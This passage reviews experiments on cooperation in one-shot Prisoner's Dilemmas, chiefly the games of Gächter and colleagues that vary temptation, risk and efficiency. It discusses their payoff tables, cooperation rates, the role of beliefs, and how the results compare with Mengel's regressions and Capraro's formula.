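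The coefficient on temptation is also negative in the 30 games that fail the condition, yet slightly positive when the 36 and the 30 are combined. This can happen because the condition sorts games by temptation. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), an earlier version of the work by Gächter, Lee and colleagues, points out that if no payoff is negative, every game meeting both conditions has a TEMPT below 0.5. Games that fail the condition tend to have higher values. For a game with RISK and EFF both at 0.5, the equation for the 36 games predicts 28% cooperation when TEMPT is 0.3, and the equation for the 30 games predicts 40% when TEMPT is 0.6. A single line through all the games can then be flat even if temptation reduces cooperation within each set. Neither decline is statistically significant, so this is a reason to distrust the zero in Mengel's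 regression, but it doesn't prove that temptation matters.

A larger pooled sample would narrow these intervals, but it would not remove the other differences between experiments. If laboratories that favour low-risk games also tend to describe them in friendlier terms, the effect of low risk estimated by a regression on payoffs will include the effect of the friendlier wording. Ordinary least squares also gives every game the same weight, however many people played it.

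Pooled studies of the K-index have similar limits. In a 2022 meta-analysis of social dilemma experiments, Yuan and colleagues reported a coefficient of 0.44 for K, so cooperation was higher where K was higher. Because K equals 1 minus the sum of greed and fear, a positive coefficient could mean either that people like larger joint gains or that they dislike larger temptations and risks. Stivers and colleagues found that no single index explains much of the variation in cooperation. Even together, Mengel's three indices account for 35% of the variation across the 73 games and only 17% across the 36, after adjusting for the number of predictors.

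## Efficiency or temptation: Gächter, Lee, Sefton and Weber, 2024

Mengel's 73 games leave the effect of temptation uncertain, so Gächter and colleagues designed games in which temptation, risk and efficiency vary independently. They picked a low and a high value for each of Mengel's three indices and wrote a payoff table for every combination.

| Game | T | R | P | S | TEMPT | RISK | EFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
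| 1 | 600 | 500 | 200 | 90 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 600 | 500 | 200 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 800 | 500 | 200 | 90 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 800 | 500 | 200 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 600 | 500 | 400 | 180 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 600 | 500 | 400 | 40 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 800 | 500 | 400 | 180 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 800 | 500 | 400 | 40 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

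The reward R is 500 tokens throughout. Games 1 and 3 differ only in T, so temptation changes and the other two indices don't. Games 1 and 2 differ only in S, which affects only risk. Changing efficiency alone requires changing both P and S. From game 5 to game 1, P falls from 400 to 200, which raises EFF from 0.20 to 0.60. RISK also depends on P, so S halves too, from 180 to 90, to keep RISK constant. Each index changes alone in four pairs of games. In all eight games, mutual cooperation gives the two players their highest combined payoff.

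### Fifteen games in the laboratory

Before using these games, Gächter and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment with 62 students at the University of Nottingham. Each student played 15 Prisoner's Dilemmas without learning any results, and one game drawn at random determined their pay. The payoffs covered almost the whole possible range of the three indices, but the indices did not vary independently.

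Cooperation ranged from 37% to 77%. In a regression on all three indices, each increase of 0.1 in EFF was associated with 4 percentage points more cooperation, and neither RISK nor TEMPT had a significant effect. The effect of efficiency was strong. In two games with T = £9.80, R = £5 and S = 0, 37% of the students cooperated when mutual defection paid £4.80 and 76% when it paid 20 pence, although defecting on a cooperator still paid nearly twice as much as cooperating with one.

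Risk had no consistent effect. With T = £12, R = £8.40 and P = £4.80, cooperation was 53% when S was £4.60, 56% when S was £2.40 and 60% when S was zero. With R at £10.80, the rates for the same values of S were 65%, 68% and 55%. Only one pair of games isolated temptation, because P was 20 pence in both and lowering R from £10.80 to £8.40 hardly changed efficiency. Cooperation fell from 77% to 66% (p = 0.09).

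### All eight games, or one

In Study 1, 162 Nottingham students and 160 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers played all eight games online. In each game, they had to answer eight questions about the payoffs correctly before choosing between options called A and B. They also estimated the chance that their partner would choose A. They learned no results until the end, when the experimenters paid them for one game. Three students and 39 workers dropped out.

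Playing several games may encourage people to respond to whatever changes from one game to the next, so in Study 2 each person played only one. About 200 Mechanical Turk workers played each game, 1,609 in all. The table also includes the predictions of Capraro's formula, which Gächter and colleagues did not test.

| Game | Students, Study 1 | Workers, Study 1 | Workers, Study 2 | Capraro's formula |
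|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 59% | 61% | 67% |
| 2 | 45% | 60% | 64% | 66% |
| 3 | 36% | 47% | 59% | 21% |
| 4 | 38% | 40% | 53% | 15% |
| 5 | 38% | 50% | 47% | 0% |
| 6 | 33% | 48% | 50% | 0% |
| 7 | 28% | 45% | 56% | 0% |
| 8 | 28% | 42% | 53% | 0% |

Averaging over the four pairs for each index gives the following changes in cooperation, in percentage points.

| Change | Students, Study 1 | Workers, Study 1 | Workers, Study 2 |
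|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPT from 0.17 to 0.38 | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| RISK from 0.55 to 0.90 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| EFF from 0.20 to 0.60 | +10 | +5 | +8 |

In the regressions, higher efficiency significantly raised cooperation in all three samples. Higher temptation significantly lowered cooperation in both Study 1 samples but not in Study 2. Risk had no significant effect in any sample.

Gächter and colleagues call temptation the most influential of the three indices in Study 1 because it has the largest regression coefficients. A 0.1 increase in TEMPT lowered cooperation by 4.1 points among students and 5.1 among workers, while a 0.1 increase in EFF raised it by 2.5 and 1.5. But efficiency differed by 0.4 between its low and high levels, and temptation by only 0.2. Over those differences, efficiency mattered at least as much as temptation among the students, and only the workers responded more to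 temptation.

In Study 2, cooperation rose by 1.8 points for each increase of 0.1 in EFF. With R at 500, that increase is a 50-token cut in the payoff for mutual defection.

### How the conclusion changed

Earlier versions of the work emphasized temptation more. Gaechter, Lee and Sefton (2020), in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas*, concluded that temptation had the largest impact and that curbing it was the most important way to improve cooperation. In the 2021 version, Gächter and colleagues still led with the finding that temptation reduces cooperation.

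Gächter and colleagues then preregistered Study 2 to confirm the Study 1 results. They based its sample size on a difference in cooperation of 20 percentage points between low and high temptation. This matches the gap between games 2 and 4 among workers in Study 1 (60% against 40%), the largest of that study's eight temptation gaps. The average gap among workers was only about 11 points. Even so, with 800 people at each level of temptation, Study 2 had an excellent chance of detecting an 11-point effect, and it found almost no effect. In the published abstract, they name only the gains from mutual cooperation as a robust influence.

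### Efficiency matters most when temptation is low

Higher efficiency raised workers' cooperation mainly when temptation was low, by about 11 points in Study 1 and 14 in Study 2. When temptation was high, it made no difference in Study 1 and raised cooperation by less than 2 points in Study 2. Among students, higher efficiency raised cooperation by about 12 points when temptation was low and 9 when it was high.

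The difference in Study 2, between 14 points and less than 2, is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. More temptation lowered cooperation by about 6 points when efficiency was high and raised it by about as much when efficiency was low. Some workers may therefore have responded to temptation even though its average effect was zero.

Altruism could explain part of this pattern. Cooperating with a defector costs 220 tokens in both games, but it gives the defector 200 more tokens in game 5 and 400 more in game 7, because T is higher in game 7. An altruist who expects defection therefore has more reason to cooperate in game 7, even though it has more temptation. In Study 2, 56% of workers cooperated in game 7, compared with 47% in game 5. The difference is not quite significant (p = 0.07), and in Study 1 it was in the opposite direction.

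### Why risk has so little effect

Gächter and colleagues suggest that risk matters only to people who expect their partner to defect, and that most of these people want to defect anyway. Altruism also weakens the effect of risk. A lower S reduces what a player earns by cooperating with a defector, but it also increases the harm of defecting on a cooperator, who is left with S. For an altruist, these two effects partly cancel out.

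Hashidate's cutoff for altruists, introduced earlier, changes most with efficiency. The cutoff, α, is the lowest value a player can place on a partner's token and still cooperate. If the player thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, α is 0.26, 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 in games 1 to 4 and 0.62, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.77 in games 5 to 8. Efficiency changes it by 0.32 to 0.38, temptation by 0.07 to 0.15 and risk by 0.04 to 0.08. The effects among students follow the same order, though students responded to temptation more strongly than these cutoffs suggest.

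The changes in risk were also smaller in money, with S changing by 70 or 140 tokens while T and P changed by 200. In the preliminary experiment, however, S fell by as much as £4.60 without a consistent effect, so the size of the change is probably not the main reason.

### Why temptation might matter only across several games

Gächter and colleagues think temptation probably mattered in Study 1 because people could compare payoff tables. Someone who sees T rise from 600 to 800 notices how much there is to gain by defecting, but someone who sees only one table can't make that comparison. People in Study 1 may also have thought the experimenters expected them to change their choices when the payoffs changed.

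If either explanation were right, people would also have responded to risk, which changed just as often. Gächter and colleagues point out that temptation matters to a self-interested player, but so does the risk of ending up with S. The smaller changes in S may have been easier to overlook.

Practice is another possibility. Cooperation in Study 1 fell by 2.3 points per game among students and 1.4 among workers, even though nobody learned any results. Over eight games, the students' decline adds up to about 16 points. The games came in random order, so this decline doesn't favour any one of them, but people who have thought through several payoff tables may focus more on what they can gain by defecting. Comparing only the first choices in Study 1 would remove both contrast and practice, but with about 35 people per game it could detect only a large effect.

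The workers in Study 2 were also older on average than those in Study 1 (38 against 34), more often on the political right (57% against 37%) and more likely to work full time. Smaller stakes are not a good explanation, because defecting on a cooperator in a high-temptation game gained $1.20 for certain in Study 2, compared with a one-in-eight chance of $3 in Study 1.

In Study 2, people were 31 percentage points less likely to cooperate when the cooperative option was labeled B than when it was labeled A. In Study 1, the labels made no clear difference. Perhaps about three in ten people in Study 2 chose A without much regard for the payoffs. Because the experimenters assigned the labels at random, such people would not bias the comparison between games, but they would shrink the measured effects. If 31% ignored the payoffs, the effect of efficiency among the rest would be 10 or 11 points,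 about the same as among students. This shrinkage cannot explain the lack of an average effect of temptation, because an effect of 11 points would still be measured as about 7.

### Temptation and the 2016 experiment

Charness and colleagues also gave each person only one game, so contrast between games cannot have affected their results. When they raised R from $3 to $6, EFF rose from 0.33 to 0.67 and TEMPT fell from 0.57 to 0.14. Based on the Study 2 coefficients, cooperation should have risen by about 7 points, but it rose by 37.

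The coefficients for students in Study 1 predict the 2016 result much better. They give a rise of about 26 points, 17 from lower temptation and 8 from higher efficiency. This suggests that temptation was responsible for much of the result, even though nobody saw more than one game. The calculation is rough, because TEMPT in the 2016 games went well beyond its range in Study 1, and in two of the four games mutual cooperation did not give the pair its highest total. But if temptation has no effect on people who see a single game, the size of the 2016 rise is hard to explain.

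### Beliefs

Participants expected more cooperation in games with high efficiency, and those who expected more cooperated more themselves. To estimate how much of each index's effect on cooperation was due to these beliefs, Gächter and colleagues multiplied the index's effect on beliefs by the effect of beliefs on cooperation. Among students, moving from low to high efficiency raised expected cooperation by about 6 points, and each extra point of expected cooperation went with 0.58 points more actual cooperation. Beliefs therefore account for 3.6 points, or 37%, of the 9.8-point effect of efficiency in the regression.

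| Share of the effect that runs through beliefs | Students, Study 1 | Workers, Study 1 | Workers, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 37% | 23% | 15% |
| Temptation | 21% | 15% | no clear effect to divide |

These shares are much smaller than in the 2016 experiment, where controlling for beliefs removed about 70% of the effect. In 2016, people guessed after choosing and earned money for accuracy. Gächter and colleagues put both tasks on the same screen, in random order, and did not pay for accuracy. Careless guesses would make the share that runs through beliefs look too small, while guesses adjusted to justify a choice would make it look too large.

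The labels give an accidental test of whether beliefs change choices. In Study 2, people expected 55 points less cooperation when the cooperative option was B, and they cooperated 31 points less. That is 0.56 points of cooperation per point of belief, almost identical to the regression estimate of 0.57. This is good evidence that beliefs cause cooperation if the label affected choices only by changing what people expected. But someone who clicks A without thinking, and then gives a high number when asked whether the partner will choose A, would produce the same pattern.

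Individual choices in Study 1 also suggest that beliefs matter, though not for everyone. Among the 32 people who cooperated in exactly four games, the average expected rate of cooperation from others was 61% in the games where they cooperated and 46% in those where they defected. But some people who cooperated in all eight games did not expect much cooperation from others. Altruism, or a sense that cooperating is right, explains their choices better than a wish to match the partner.

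### Choices in the unexpected direction

In Study 1, a quarter of the students defected in all eight games, 8% always cooperated, and 67% switched at least once as the payoffs changed. Among workers, 17% always defected, 13% always cooperated, and 70% switched.

Gächter and colleagues then counted unexpected choices, in which someone cooperated in the less favourable game of a pair and defected in the more favourable one. The table shows the share of people who did this at least once in the four pairs for each index.

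| Index that differs | Students | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| RISK | 37% | 43% |
| TEMPT | 31% | 32% |
| EFF | 30% | 36% |

They also report that only 24% of students and 16% of workers never made an unexpected choice for any index. These figures make sense as shares of the people who switched choices between games. They cannot be shares of all participants, because a third of the students and 30% of the workers made the same choice in every game and so could not have made an unexpected one. If so, about half of all students and six in ten workers made at least one unexpected choice.

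The students who switched were only somewhat more consistent than if they had tossed coins. About 55% of them made at least one unexpected choice for the risk index, 46% for temptation and 45% for efficiency. Someone who tossed a coin in every game would have a 68% chance of doing so for any given index.

Some unexpected choices may have been deliberate. An altruist who expects cooperation has more reason to cooperate when S is low, because defecting would hurt the partner more. That might be why unexpected choices were most common for risk. Altruism can't explain the unexpected choices for efficiency, because raising efficiency lowers the altruist's cutoff whatever the partner does. People could still make such choices if their beliefs changed between games or they became less cooperative with practice. But the figures don't fit well with the idea that most people have a fixed threshold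 and cooperate in every game that meets it. Many people seem undecided, and better payoffs make them somewhat more likely to cooperate.

### Changing the punishment instead of the reward

None of the eight games raises the reward for mutual cooperation (R). Efficiency is higher in games 1 to 4 because mutual defection pays less (P is lower), so the experiment shows that people cooperate more when mutual defection leaves both players worse off. We can conclude that a higher R would have the same effect only if we assume that people respond to the gap between R and P, regardless of which one changes.

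Doubling T and R in game 5, which has payoffs of 600, 500, 400 and 180, gives 1,200, 1,000, 400 and 180. These are the payoffs of game 1, all doubled. If doubling all the stakes has little effect on behaviour, the difference between games 5 and 1 shows the effect of doubling both the reward and the temptation payoff. Cooperation was higher in game 1 by 11 points among students, 9 points among workers in Study 1, and 14 points in Study 2. Schneider and Shields found only slightly less cooperation when they multiplied all payoffs by five, which gives the assumption some support.

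Another objection is that a player who cooperates with a defector loses less in game 1 (110 tokens) than in game 5 (220 tokens), although RISK, as a proportion, is the same. People who think in absolute amounts may have responded to this smaller loss. But the loss changes by even more from game 5 to game 6, rising from 220 to 360 tokens, and cooperation fell by only 5 points among students and 2 among workers in Study 1, and rose by 3 in Study 2. The smaller loss therefore probably explains little of the efficiency effect.

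The coefficients can also be used to forecast cooperation in Capraro's game. Raising μ from 1 to 4 increases efficiency and reduces temptation, so cooperation should rise by about 14 points based on the student sample, 13 based on the workers in Study 1, and 6 based on Study 2. The fitted increase in the multiplied-transfer experiment was 7 or 8 points, while the formula predicts an increase of 75.

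### The formula's predictions for the eight games

In game 1, the incentive to abandon mutual cooperation is 600 − 500 = 100 and the risk is 500 − 200 = 300, so Capraro's forecast probability of defection is 25%. The value of cooperating is 0.75 × 500 + 0.25 × 90 = 397.5, well above the 200 from mutual defection. If both players cooperate with probability q, each expects 200 + 290q + 10q², and the smallest q that gives 397.5 is 67%. In game 5, the incentive and the risk are both 100, so the forecast probability of defection is 50%. The value of cooperating is 340, less than the 400 from mutual defection, so the formula predicts that everyone will defect. It also predicts this for games 6, 7 and 8.

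The formula ranks the games fairly well by cooperation rate. Its rank correlation with the observed rates is about 0.8 among students and in Study 2, and about 0.5 among workers in Study 1. It correctly implies that risk hardly matters, and it predicts that efficiency has a much larger effect when temptation is low, as it did among the workers.

The predicted rates themselves are far off. The formula predicts zero cooperation in games 5 to 8, but the average was 32% among students, 46% among workers in Study 1 and 52% in Study 2. Cooperation was 11 to 15 points higher in games 1 and 2 than in those four games, but the predicted difference is 66 points. The formula's average error is 26 points for students, 31 for workers in Study 1 and 36 for Study 2. Guessing 50% for every game would have given average errors of only 13, 6 and 6 points.

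Averaged over the three samples, the formula's predictions are closest to the observed cooperation rates in games 1 and 2. Game 1 is almost exactly Capraro's game at μ = 3, because the gain from defecting is 100 tokens against a cooperator and 110 against a defector. The observed rates of 49%, 59% and 61% are somewhat below the predicted 67%. In the transfer experiment, about 50% of participants gave everything at μ = 3, and the average transfer was about 63%.

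One game in the preliminary experiment tests the formula at μ = 1, where predicted cooperation is still zero. The payoffs were £8, £6, £4 and £2. Subtracting £2 from each and halving the results gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is Capraro's game at μ = 1, and neither step changes the prediction. Of the 62 students, 56% cooperated. Gächter and colleagues had doubled the payoffs from a 2003 experiment by Simpson, in which 45% cooperated. Unlike the people in the transfer experiment, these students could not compromise by giving half, so partial giving cannot explain why so many cooperated.
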